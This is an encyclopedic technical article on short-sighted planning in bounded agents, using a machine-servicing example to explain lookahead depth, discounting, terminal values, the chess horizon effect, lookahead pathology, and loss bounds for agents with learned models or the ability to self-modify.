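# Short-sighted planning in bounded agents on long tasks

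## What a planning horizon is

An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future it considers the consequences of its actions when deciding what to do. The agent may be a person, a firm, the controller of a chemical plant or an AI system. If important consequences arrive after the horizon ends, the agent can make a sensible choice at every step and still fail at the task. For example, it may wear out a machine or spend a year's budget by March. Control engineers, economists and AI researchers have all worked on this problem, but they often use the same words to mean different things.

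In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth illustrate planning horizons with a dog. A dog that runs to its owner when called is acting for a reward it will get a little later, so it looks beyond the present moment. Plausibly it does nothing for a reward that is months away, whereas people work hard now to have a holiday next year. Poole and Mackworth call an agent that looks only one time step ahead "greedy or myopic". Some horizons have no fixed length. A traveller plans as far as the destination, however many steps that takes, and a legged robot has to keep its balance for as long as it is switched on.

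A state describes the agent's situation, including everything about the past that still matters for the future. In each state, the agent picks an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly zero or negative) and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, and the return is the total reward over the task.

A policy's return measures its quality, however far ahead the agent looked when choosing its actions. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explicitly distinguishes the evaluation horizon, which the problem fixes, from the planning horizon, which is a setting of the planner and can be different. A policy is myopic if it comes from a planning horizon too short to include consequences that matter for the task, so a three-step horizon may be ample for one task but too short for another.

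### A machine that needs servicing

For example, a machine might earn 10 in each period it runs and 0 in each period it is serviced. The third run since the last service still earns 10 but permanently wrecks the machine. The task lasts 30 periods. The state consists of the machine's condition (zero, one or two runs since the last service, or wrecked) and the number of periods left.

A planner that looks one step ahead compares 10 for running the machine with 0 for servicing it, so it runs the machine. After three runs the machine is wrecked, and the planner earns nothing in the other 27 periods, for a return of 30. The best policy is to repeat a cycle of two runs and one service for the first 27 periods, then run in all of the last three, because nothing comes afterwards. That makes 21 runs and 9 services, for a return of 210. No policy does better, because the first 27 periods divide into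 nine blocks of three, and the machine survives a block only if it is idle for at least one period in it.

The wreck is an example of a trap, a state that is attractive to enter and costly or impossible to leave. Everything turns on the decision after two runs. Lookahead depth, written k, is the number of future steps the agent works out before it acts, and the best totals it can find from that point are these:

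| Lookahead depth (k) | Run now | Service now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | run |
| 2 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 | tie |
| 3 | 10 + 0 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 | service |

The two-step planner can foresee that the machine will be dead next period, but it looks only far enough ahead to count one period in which a working machine would produce a return, so its two options tie. If it tosses a coin at each tie, its expected return over the 30 periods is about 50. One more step of lookahead removes the tie.

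A three-step planner with a fresh machine finds that its best plan is to run three times, for 30, because the wreck comes at the last step it considers. If it carried out that whole plan, it would do no better than the one-step planner. It avoids the wreck through receding-horizon planning, which means planning several steps, taking only the first, then planning again. After two runs, it looks three steps ahead, sees that another run would lose it two later paying periods, and services the machine instead. (After one run, running and servicing tie at 20, and the planner has to break the tie by running. If it services instead, the machine survives but runs only every other period.) Engineers call this method model predictive control. Replanning also corrects for surprises, because the agent starts each plan from what it has just observed. It doesn't help a planner with k = 1, which replans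 every period but never sees the later periods it would lose.

### Discounting

An agent can also look ahead without limit but give less weight to later rewards. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay, so a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 10γ³. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This sum gives the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that still count. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10, so the endless stream is worth as much as ten undiscounted rewards of 1. The effective horizon is only a guide because the weights shrink gradually. At γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the first ten steps.

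Now let the machine's task go on for ever, and put the agent once more at the point where it has run twice. If it runs, it gets 10 and then nothing. Suppose it services once and then runs the machine to destruction. That plan is worth 10γ + 10γ² + 10γ³, which matches 10 only if

γ + γ² + γ³ ≥ 1,

and this holds from γ ≈ 0.544 upwards. An agent that keeps up the servicing for ever gets 10(γ + γ²)/(1 − γ³), and setting that equal to 10 leads back to the same condition. At γ = 0.5, for instance, one service followed by three runs is worth 8.75, so the agent takes the 10. It has made no mistake in its sums. It knows that the machine will die and prefers the money now. The effective horizon at the threshold is about 2.2 steps, which sits, as one would hope, between the depth at which the lookahead planner ties and the depth at which it services.

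### What the agent assumes about the end of its view

A planner that looks k steps ahead has to estimate what the state at the end of those steps is worth. This estimate is called the terminal value, and the sums in the table set it to zero. With correct terminal values, even a one-step planner makes the right choices. In period 3, after two runs, running the machine again gives 10 plus the value of a wreck, which is 0. Servicing it gives 0 plus the value of a fresh machine with 27 periods to go, which is 190. The planner therefore services the machine, and if its terminal values stay correct, it collects the full 210.

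Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, note that if an agent uses the true long-run value at the end of its lookahead, planning any number of steps ahead, even one, gives the same answer as planning over an endless horizon. This requires that the discount factor be the same throughout and that the agent face no hard constraints beyond the horizon. For a truck in traffic, nobody can compute the true value because other drivers react to the truck, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate it. In simulated highway traffic, their combined controller had no collisions and the lowest cost of any configuration they compared. They recommend a version that looks only three steps ahead.

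In the machine example, a very rough terminal estimate is enough. Suppose the one-step planner values any working machine at 15 and a wreck at 0, regardless of wear or time left. It then runs the machine if it has had fewer than two runs, since running is worth 10 + 15 and servicing 15, and services it after two, when servicing is worth 15 and running only 10. It earns 200, and its only error is a pointless service in the last period. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, observes that the terminal estimate can also be simple, even primitive, in much larger problems, especially if the planner looks several steps ahead before relying on it. He finds the same design in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which searches many moves deep and then applies a trained evaluator to the positions it reaches. *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction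 Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021) adds that the more accurate the terminal value, the shorter the horizon that still gives good control. The number of steps an agent plans ahead is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of its foresight.

The vocabulary is also most confusing here. Bertsekas uses "one-step lookahead" to mean the next cost plus a terminal value, which may account for costs far in the future. Poole and Mackworth's one-step agent has no such estimate. "Effective planning horizon" can refer to 1/(1−γ), but *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) uses it for something unrelated, the window length beyond which further information about the future adds no profit. *How long is long enough?* (2024) defines a related term from energy storage, the forecast horizon, as a plan length at which the first decisions are already optimal for the infinite-horizon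 problem, regardless of later prices. Similarly, three steps are enough for the decision after two runs, because looking further ahead doesn't change the answer.

### Bounded agents

Looking ahead can take a lot of computation. Choosing between two actions in each of 30 periods gives 2³⁰ possible sequences, a little over a billion. The machine is an easy case because only its wear and the time left matter, so a planner can merge nearly all of those sequences. Few real tasks can be simplified this much. A bounded agent is one whose limits of computation, information, memory or means keep it from the best possible policy. By this definition, every real agent facing a hard task is bounded.

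The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s wanted to replace the all-calculating "economic man" with a kind of rationality that real organisms could achieve. One of his examples was chess, where exact calculation would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon proposed satisficing, which means setting a threshold for a good-enough outcome (an aspiration level) and searching only until some option meets it. Satisficing has lasted well as a description of people and firms, but it gives less guidance on which limited agent one ought to build.

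In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian object to the usual ideal in AI, a program that would eventually find the right action, because a chess program of this sort may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They propose bounded optimality instead, which means using the best program a given machine can run. Formally, this is the program whose execution in the intended environments has the highest expected value, counting the effects of delays, among all programs the hardware can execute. An agent running it is optimal by definition, though its individual actions may fall short of ideal.

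If we judge programs rather than actions, a bounded agent need not be myopic, and an agent that does no planning at all may follow a far-sighted policy. For the machine, a very good program counts to two, services it and starts again. The program earns 200 without looking any steps ahead, because whoever wrote it had already looked ahead.

### Four sources of short-sightedness

Suppose an agent has just run the machine for the third time. It could have done so for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies, and someone who sees only that run cannot tell which reason applies.

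The agent may give the future little weight, as it does when γ is below 0.544. A faster computer would not help, because the agent would only reach the same preference sooner. Keeping the machine running requires changing what the agent values or the rewards it receives.

The agent may instead compute too little. An agent with k = 1 and no terminal value can care about period 30 as much as period 1 and still wreck the machine, because its calculation leaves out the later loss. More lookahead or a better terminal value helps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this fault in agents built on language models. The agents answered questions by moving from fact to fact through a network. The result of every move was known in advance and a correct path always existed, so ignorance of the environment could not explain the failures. Agents that scored one move at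 a time often chose a first move that looked good but turned out badly. The different planning methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the researchers forced the bad one, so most of the damage came from the first step. The default model was a small one, LLaMA 3.1 8B, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the test does show that too short a view is enough by itself to cause the failure.

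A wrong model of the world can also produce the same third run. Suppose the agent looks all 30 periods ahead but believes that the machine never breaks. It expects 300 and gets 30. Looking further ahead would not help this agent, and it can make results worse when a model is only somewhat wrong, because errors accumulate with each predicted step. In *HaM-World* (2026), where a planner used a learned model, the best horizon for each of four simulated control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. With a 20-step horizon, the planner performed 8.8% to 85.8% worse on three of the four tasks than it did with its usual six-step horizon. Jiang and colleagues give a mathematical reason why an agent that has estimated its model from little data may do better with a horizon shorter than the task's own. A short horizon can therefore be a sensible choice for an agent that knows little about its world.

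The remaining source of a short horizon is training. Many AI systems learn a policy by trial and error and do little or no explicit planning when they act. Suppose the trainer gives the machine's operator practice sessions of three periods, each starting with a fresh machine. Running the machine in all three periods scores 30, and any session that includes a service scores at most 20, so the operator learns to always run the machine. If it is then put in charge for 30 periods, it wrecks the machine in the third, even though it has no discount factor or lookahead. The short horizon came from how the practice sessions were scored, so correcting it means changing the scoring. Designers sometimes want a short horizon, and in AI safety "myopia" often names a property to aim for. Dakara and abramdemski, in an entry on the forum LessWrong, describe a perfectly myopic agent as one that optimises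 only for the current query or task and does not try to influence what comes later.

The four can occur together, and they sometimes overlap. For example, designers often choose a low discount factor to save computation, and a terminal value learned from short practice sessions passes the fault in the training on to a planner that looks sound. Distinguishing them still matters because an experiment that lengthens an agent's lookahead and finds no improvement has ruled out only one of the four.

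### Failures that only resemble short sight

An agent with a good plan can also fail a long task. It may forget how many times it has run the machine since the last service, or it may know that a service is due and press the wrong button. These errors can do the same damage as a short planning horizon, but they have a different cause.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. To test execution alone, they gave language models both the plan and the knowledge it required. Each model received a list of words paired with numbers. On each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, accuracy on the whole task had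 fallen below 50% even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the models tested without room to reason before answering.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and errors can't be corrected, the probability that all t steps succeed is pᵗ. At 99% per step, an operator has about a 74% chance of getting through the machine's 30 periods without an error, and about a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps. The models did worse than this formula implies because their accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues attributed the fall partly to the growing length of the text the model had to work from and partly to the model's own earlier errors. When they planted more mistakes in the record, the model made more mistakes afterward. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this second effect, and the best of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.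 Failure on a long task is therefore weak evidence of a short planning horizon unless someone has checked that the agent could remember and carry out a good plan if it had one.

A planning horizon is also different from the task time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The task time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time skilled humans need, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it as a measure of a task's difficulty, and the AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. In a later note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

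A system's task time horizon doesn't measure how far ahead it looks when it chooses. A system might finish a day's worth of programming with hardly any explicit lookahead, by relying on good habits and a good sense of which half-finished programs are promising. Conversely, a planner that works out all 30 periods of the machine may be unable to write code. Poor planning presumably lowers a system's task time horizon, but so do poor memory, poor vision and not knowing the subject.

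### When a good step does lasting harm

Most short-sighted choices are harmless. If an agent's current actions don't affect the rewards available later, picking the largest immediate reward at each step also gives the largest total reward. A short-sighted agent goes wrong because of particular features of the task, and changing them one at a time shows how each contributes to the failure.

The first condition for a short-sighted mistake is a delay between an action and its cost. If the third run cost 100 in the same period in which it paid 10, the one-step planner would see a loss of 90 and service the machine. The delay matters only if it puts the cost beyond the agent's horizon, so a planner with k = 1 misses a cost delayed by one period, while a planner with k = 10 takes it into account.

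The loss from an oversight depends on whether the damage can be reversed. If a wrecked machine can be used again after two idle periods, the planner that always runs it earns 30 in every five periods, or 180 over the task. The best possible return is still 210. The planner is as short-sighted as before, but it loses only a seventh of that return, compared with six sevenths when the wreck is permanent.

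Harm can also accumulate. Each early run does too little damage to notice, but together the runs destroy the machine, and an agent that examines each run separately finds nothing wrong until the last. A budget can be overspent in the same way, through purchases that were each affordable on the day, and fish stocks and groundwater can be depleted like this too.

Better foresight may change nothing when the losses fall on others. Imagine an operator whose shift ends after the third period and who keeps what the machine earns until then. Running the machine in all three periods earns 30, while servicing it would leave at most 20. The operator will wreck the machine even with all 30 periods in view, because the 27 lost periods belong to somebody else. Agents who draw on a shared stock are in a similar position when each use leaves less for the others, so the stock may run out whether or not they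 can see far ahead.

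## Mathematical results on one agent's horizon

The most a single agent can lose by planning over a short horizon depends mainly on how accurately it values the state at the end of its lookahead. If these terminal values are nearly right, the maximum loss falls steadily as the agent looks further ahead. If it has no terminal values, for every fixed depth there is some longer task in which it earns no reward. Both results assume a correct model of the world. When the agent has learned its model from little data, looking further ahead can make its choices worse.

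### The cost of a wrong terminal value

We assume a receding-horizon planner with a correct model, a discount factor γ below 1, a lookahead depth of k, and terminal values that are wrong by at most ε in any state.

The terminal value lies k steps away and so counts with weight γᵏ, which means that the total the agent computes for any action is off by at most γᵏε. At worst, it underrates the best action by that much and overrates another action by the same amount. It therefore never picks an action more than 2γᵏε worse than the best one. It can make a mistake of that size at every step, and a mistake t steps from now counts with weight γᵗ. Adding up 2γᵏε(1 + γ + γ² + …) gives

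loss ≤ 2γᵏε/(1−γ).

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on planning with learned models, states the case k = 1 as a lemma. The general case also follows from that lemma, because each extra step of lookahead multiplies the largest error in the estimate by at most γ.

At γ = 0.99, the bound halves with about every 69 steps of lookahead. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can collect more than 100, and that the terminal values are off by at most 5. The bound is then 1,000 × 0.99ᵏ. At k = 1 it is 990, which is useless because the agent cannot lose more than 100. The bound first drops below 100 at k = 230 and below 10 at k = 459. At γ = 0.9, no policy can collect more than 10. If the terminal values are again off by at most 5% of the maximum, 22 steps bring the bound below a tenth of that maximum. An agent that cares about the distant future therefore needs either very long lookahead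 or very good terminal values for the bound to guarantee a small loss.

Most agents will do much better than this bound, because it covers the worst-case task and pattern of errors. If the best action in every state is better than the second-best by more than 2γᵏε, the agent makes no mistakes. In the machine example, the crude terminal values caused only one unnecessary service.

Still, the bound cannot be tightened in general. For example, a tenant can leave a worthless flat at any time for free, while staying costs 2γᵏε per period. After leaving, the tenant neither earns nor pays anything, so the right choice is to leave now. However, the tenant's terminal values are ε too high for the situation k−1 periods after leaving and ε too low for the situation k periods after leaving. The plan "leave now" ends k periods after leaving and scores −γᵏε. The plan "stay one more period, then leave"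 costs 2γᵏε but ends k−1 periods after leaving, where it gains γᵏε, so it also scores −γᵏε. A tenant who breaks the tie by staying faces the same tie next period. If the tenant breaks it the same way every time, they never leave and lose the full 2γᵏε/(1−γ) that the bound allows.

The harm here comes from replanning at every step. A tenant who finished each plan before making another would be out after one period. For agents that commit in this way, the divisor in the bound is 1−γᵏ instead of 1−γ, which is the form that *TD-M(PC)²* gives for longer lookahead. At γ = 0.99 and k = 10, this makes the bound almost ten times smaller. Replanning is valuable when the world is unpredictable, but in a predictable world it means the agent can be misled by the same wrong estimate at every step.

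### Scores that ignore the future

Wang and colleagues prove harsher results about agents with no terminal values. They start with an agent that gives each available action a score and takes the action with the highest one. They do not require the score to reflect any later reward. A task with two moves is then enough to ruin the agent:

```
         ┌── a (score 1, reward 0) ── only move, reward 0 ── end    return 0
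start ───┤
         └── b (score 0, reward 0) ── only move, reward M ── end    return M
```

The agent takes a and gets nothing, although b would have led to a reward of M. Since M can be any number, the agent's loss has no upper limit.

Beam search, a common way to search more widely, keeps the B partial plans with the best total scores so far instead of only one. To make it fail, Wang and colleagues give the start state B+1 copies of a alongside the single b. Every copy outscores b, so b drops out of the beam after the first move, before the search reaches its reward. A beam two places wider would keep b in this task, but adding two more copies of a would make that beam fail too.

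An agent that adds up the rewards of both moves solves the task immediately, because it finds a total of 0 for a and M for b. Wang and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, because the agent simulates one step beyond the action it is considering. Counted as in the machine example, this is k = 2. An agent with k = 1 would find a reward of 0 for both actions and have to guess.

No fixed depth is safe, however. To show this, Wang and colleagues build a task out of segments that are each k+1 steps long. At the start of a segment, the agent chooses between two paths that pay nothing for k steps. On the last step of the segment, one path pays the largest possible reward, R, and the other pays nothing. A planner with depth k sees only zeros on both sides, and the task is set up so that its tie-break favours the wrong path. Over a task of H steps, the planner therefore loses R for every full segment,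 which comes to

R × ⌊(H−1)/(k+1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 30 steps and a largest reward of 10, the loss is 140 at k = 1, 90 at k = 2, 50 at k = 4 and 20 at k = 9.

This formula gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the bound is mild because the agent loses only one reward per mistake and then gets a fresh start. The loss is much larger in a task with a trap, where the wrong path never gives a reward and the agent can't leave it. If the right path gives R at every step after the first k, the planner loses R × (H−k), which at k = 4 is 260 instead of 50. Doubling the lookahead roughly halves the loss in the segmented task, but it barely helps in the task with the trap until the agent can see the first reward.

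Wang and colleagues apply these results to language models. They define step-by-step reasoning as choosing by scores of this kind, and conclude that reasoning is not planning. The proofs are sound, but the conclusion about language models depends on that definition. The agent in the tree fails because its score for b leaves out M, not because it scores one action at a time. The one-step planner with correct terminal values also scores one action at a time, and it services the machine whenever it should.

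A language model's choice of action may well take later consequences into account. A model that reasons in writing can look two steps ahead by noting that a leads nowhere and that b leads to M, and then pick b. The proof does not cover this case, because it fixes the scores first and then places M behind the action with the lower score. A model that reads a description of the task forms its scores with M already in place. Training on the outcomes of whole tasks can have a similar effect, because it makes the model more likely to take actions that tend to end well and moves its scores towards long-run values.

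Wang and colleagues accept part of this. They describe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as planning done in advance and stored in the model's parameters. On simulated household tasks, they compared FLARE, their own planner with explicit lookahead, with a model trained in this way to think before acting, which they credit with partial lookahead. The trained model succeeded in 77.4% of tasks and FLARE in 77.8%. Results this close make it hard to believe that the trained model was choosing like the agent in the proof. The success rate does not prove that the model simulated consequences either, since it may have learned good habits for that kind of task. The theorems establish what happens to an agent whose scores ignore the future, but only experiments can show whether a particular language model is such an agent.

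### The horizon effect

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, described a related problem in chess programs, which he called the horizon effect. Unpredictable errors arise when a program stops searching at some point and applies a fixed evaluation to the position it has reached.

ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from a doctoral thesis in which Black's pawns are going to capture a white bishop. Any human player can see this at once, but the program playing White searches only three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn). If a bishop counts as three points and a pawn as one, the calculation in a position like this might go as follows. If White makes a quiet move, Black takes the bishop on the second half-move, and the program calculates a loss of three points. If White instead offers a pawn in a way that Black has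 to answer, Black takes the pawn on the second half-move, White moves on the third, and the search stops with the bishop still on the board. The program calculates a loss of one point, so it gives up the pawn. On White's next turn the bishop is still doomed, and giving up another pawn again scores better than losing the bishop. If White gives up two pawns this way before losing the bishop, it loses five points instead of three.

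Tony Marsland's 1992 definition, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, covers both parts of this fault. The delaying moves hide an inevitable loss and do needless damage of their own. Like the tenant who never leaves, the program can always put the loss off once more, because its search limit moves forward with every turn. A deeper search helps in any given position, but a longer string of sacrifices can push the loss past the new limit too. A better terminal value removes the problem. If the evaluation counted a trapped bishop as already lost, the program would gain nothing by delaying.

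### When deeper search chooses worse

Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that there is an infinite class of game trees in which searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random. Researchers call this lookahead pathology. Chess programs, however, do play better when they search deeper.

A simplified game shows how it can happen. Every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player about to move. It is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost otherwise. Assume that positions are independent and that about 38% are lost, the only proportion that stays the same from level to level. Now suppose that a program misjudges a random 1% of the positions at the end of its search and works backwards from there.

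One level up, a lost position looks won if the program has misjudged either of the two positions after it, so the error rate for lost positions is about 2%. A won position looks lost only if the program has misjudged every winning move, which happens about 0.8% of the time. The average error rate rises from 1% to about 1.2%. It keeps rising at each level and reaches about 7.5% after ten levels.

This is compatible with the bound for k-step lookahead. Taking the best of several totals cannot increase the largest error among them, and discounting shrinks it. The simplified game has no discounting, and the largest possible error, mistaking a loss for a win, is present from the start, but the share of positions that the program gets wrong grows with depth.

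The example assumes that neighbouring positions are unrelated and that the program judges positions no better near the end of the game than at the beginning. Both assumptions are far from true of chess, which probably explains why searching deeper helps there. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, published thirty years after the first results, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) still listed as open the question of which combinations of factors most influence the pathology. The pathology can also occur without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* examines it in programs that find routes across maps from commercial computer games, where one agent searches alone and has no time to spare for extra steps of search.

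### Planning with a model learned from little data

The agents so far knew the rules of their world. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the one-step bound to an agent whose model is partly wrong. If α is the model's largest error, the loss is at most

2(γε + α + γα(V_max − V_min)/2)/(1−γ),

where V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest values that a state can have. The last term in the bracket is usually the serious one, because a small error about where an action leads is multiplied by the whole range of values. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and an α of only 0.01, the model's errors alone bring the bound to about 101, which is more than the agent could ever collect.

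*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) argues that longer lookahead makes an agent more robust to certain errors, including errors in the terminal values, which count for less the further away they are. But in the corresponding bound in *TD-M(PC)²*, the model's error at step t is multiplied by t, so that part of the bound grows with every step of lookahead. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore lets the horizon vary from state to state. The agent learns how accurate its model is around each state and plans further where the model is more accurate. In the paper's experiments, this method learned significantly more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

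Jiang and colleagues found a deeper reason to keep the horizon short. They consider an agent that tries every action n times in every state, estimates from those trials where each action leads, and then computes the best policy as if the estimates were exact. The task itself has a discount factor γ_eval, and the agent plans with a discount factor γ that is no larger. With probability at least 1−δ, the agent's loss, measured in the real world and at γ_eval, is at most the sum of two terms:

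R_max × (γ_eval − γ) / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ))

and

2R_max/(1−γ)² × √( log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n ).

Here R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities, given the rewards and the discount factor γ.

The first term is the price of ignoring the future. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ_eval) and 1/(1−γ), and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second is the price of trusting a poor model. It shrinks as the data grow, but it rises with the square of the effective horizon that the agent plans with. For a task with γ_eval = 0.99, the figures are:

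| Planning discount factor (γ) | Effective horizon | Ignoring the future, in units of R_max | Multiplier on the model's error, 2/(1−γ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 98 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 20,000 |

The number of candidate policies, |Π|, also rises with γ. At γ = 0 the agent takes the largest immediate reward, so there is only one candidate if there are no ties. Raising γ never removes a candidate. When γ is close enough to 1, nearly any policy could be the best one, and with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are candidates. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in statistics, where a very flexible curve fits the noise in a small sample. If an action happens to lead to a rich state both times the agent tries it, the agent's model assigns that outcome a probability of 1. A far-sighted agent may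 change its whole policy because of this lucky result, which has little effect on a short-sighted agent's policy.

In experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions to learn from. The loss plotted against γ formed a U-shaped curve. Very short horizons did badly, intermediate ones did best, and the full horizon did worse again. With more data, the best horizon moved closer to the full one. But a longer horizon always looked better when judged by the agent's own model, so the agent would not notice the problem from its own calculations.

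Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) reproduced the U-shaped curve in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but also showed that the bound is loose. For these random tasks, the bound favours γ = 0 when the agent has fewer than about 50,000 samples of each action in each state, and the full horizon when it has more than about 900,000. In the experiments, intermediate horizons performed best with a few dozen short runs. The bound therefore explains why an intermediate horizon is best, but doesn't help identify which one.

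The random tasks also make bad choices easy to recover from, because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states. A short horizon is riskier for an agent that can permanently wreck its machine, and the best γ for that agent could be much higher with the same amount of data.

*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) shows that lowering the discount factor has the same effect on an agent's policy as keeping the task's own γ and assuming that each action has a small probability of sending the agent to a random state. The possibility of a random jump adds the same amount to the value of every action, so that added value doesn't affect which action is best. The assumption affects the policy only by reducing the weight of the agent's predictions about later states, as a lower discount factor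 does. For example, planning at 0.9 when the task's discount factor is 0.99 gives the same policy as planning at 0.99 and assuming that one action in eleven leads to a random state.

A weakness of lowering the discount factor is that it applies the same discount everywhere, while a sensible agent would doubt its model most where it has the least data. The amount of data needed to overcome the agent's doubt is then greatest where it has already seen the most. Rathnam and colleagues expected the method to do worse than its rivals when data were unevenly spread, but their tests of this were inconclusive. In one task, where the agent chose between a small reward nearby and a large one further away, shortening the horizon stopped helping once the data came mostly from a policy that was already good.

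An agent that plans over a short horizon because its data are poor should lengthen that horizon as it learns. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) worked this out in *POMRL* for an agent that faces a series of related tasks with only a few trials in each. The agent starts each new task with the average of what it learned in the earlier ones, then adjusts this to the new data. When it has seen more tasks, or the tasks are more alike, its starting model is better and it can usefully plan further ahead.

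### Seeing only part of the state

Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a shorter horizon can also be better when an agent cannot observe everything that matters about its situation, as is often the case for real agents. They use the Blackwell discount factor, the point beyond which making the agent more patient no longer changes its best policy. For the endless version of the machine, it is about 0.544. Planning with a higher discount factor brings no benefit and leaves the agent more exposed to errors in its model.

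How much an agent loses below that point depends on the task. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari had identified features of a task that limit the loss when the model is accurate. One is how much the agent's action changes the probabilities of the next state. If a system recommends films to people whose later tastes don't depend on its current recommendations, this influence is zero and short-sighted planning loses nothing. Lefebvre and Durand prove that hiding part of the state can only reduce this influence, as measured by what the agent can see. An agent that can't tell which state it is in has less control over what happens next, so it gains less from looking ahead.

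They tested this on 10,000 random tasks with ten states each. They merged the states into eight, six, four, two and finally one group, and the agent could not tell apart states in the same group. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of groups fell, and when the agent could not distinguish any states, the myopic policy was the best available. They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the longest horizon did best. With some noise, a shorter horizon could do better, and with a lot of noise no agent learned the task at any horizon.

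These results are suggestive but not general. In the random tasks, the agent acted only on its latest observation, whereas an agent with a memory could infer some of what was hidden. The tasks were also of the same forgiving kind as those of Jiang and colleagues. Lefebvre and Durand point out that a few states can be enough to make the Blackwell discount factor very high, and a trap would have this effect.

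### Agents that can change themselves

All of these agents choose in the same way throughout the task. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) ask what happens if an agent can also choose the policy it will follow from the next step on. Everitt and colleagues had earlier proved that this option is harmless for a perfectly rational agent. Tětek and his co-authors consider agents that are not perfectly rational, in different ways, and measure how much value an agent can lose from step t onwards, counted afresh from that step.

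One agent optimises perfectly but discounts too heavily. Its loss can be large but does not grow over time. In the worst case, it chooses full rewards now and nothing later over nothing now and full rewards later, with the switch coming when its discounting has halved the weight of a reward. If the right discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, this takes about seven steps, and the agent can lose about 87 of a possible 100. The ability to rewrite itself does not increase the loss, because the agent already has the best policy by its own standards and so has no reason to change it. The same is true of a perfect optimiser with slightly wrong goals or beliefs about the world.

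The outcome is different for an agent that has the right goals and beliefs but sometimes makes suboptimal choices. Suppose that its overall plan, judged at the start, is within ε of the best. A loss that arrives at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ of its size at the start, so a plan can contain a loss of up to

ε/γᵗ⁻¹

at step t and still be within ε of the best. The only other limit is 1/(1−γ), which is everything the agent could collect from then on. For example, an agent could behave perfectly for several hundred steps and then hand over to a policy that always does the wrong thing. Seen from the start, the handover is so far away that it hardly counts.

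At γ = 0.99, the possible loss doubles about every 69 steps. If it starts at 1% of the maximum, it can reach 100% after about 460 steps. At γ = 0.9, this takes only about 45. Lowering an agent's discount factor, whether to save computation or as a safeguard, therefore means the agent could go completely wrong sooner. But a wrong discount factor can do more damage early on. In the example above, an agent with the wrong discount factor can lose 87% of the value from the first step, while the agent that makes occasional mistakes needs more than 400 steps to do as badly.

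Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, and that doing so has no direct effect on the world or on its rewards. They also assume that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, that the agent discounts rewards exponentially, that the task never ends, that the agent is separate from its environment, and that nobody can correct it. The results describe the worst case, so they do not imply that a typical agent would deteriorate like this. The growing loss matters only to someone who gives later steps more weight than the discount factor does. If the discount factor reflects what people want, the whole loss is worth at most ε to them, but if a designer chose it because planning further ahead took too much computation, the later losses are real.

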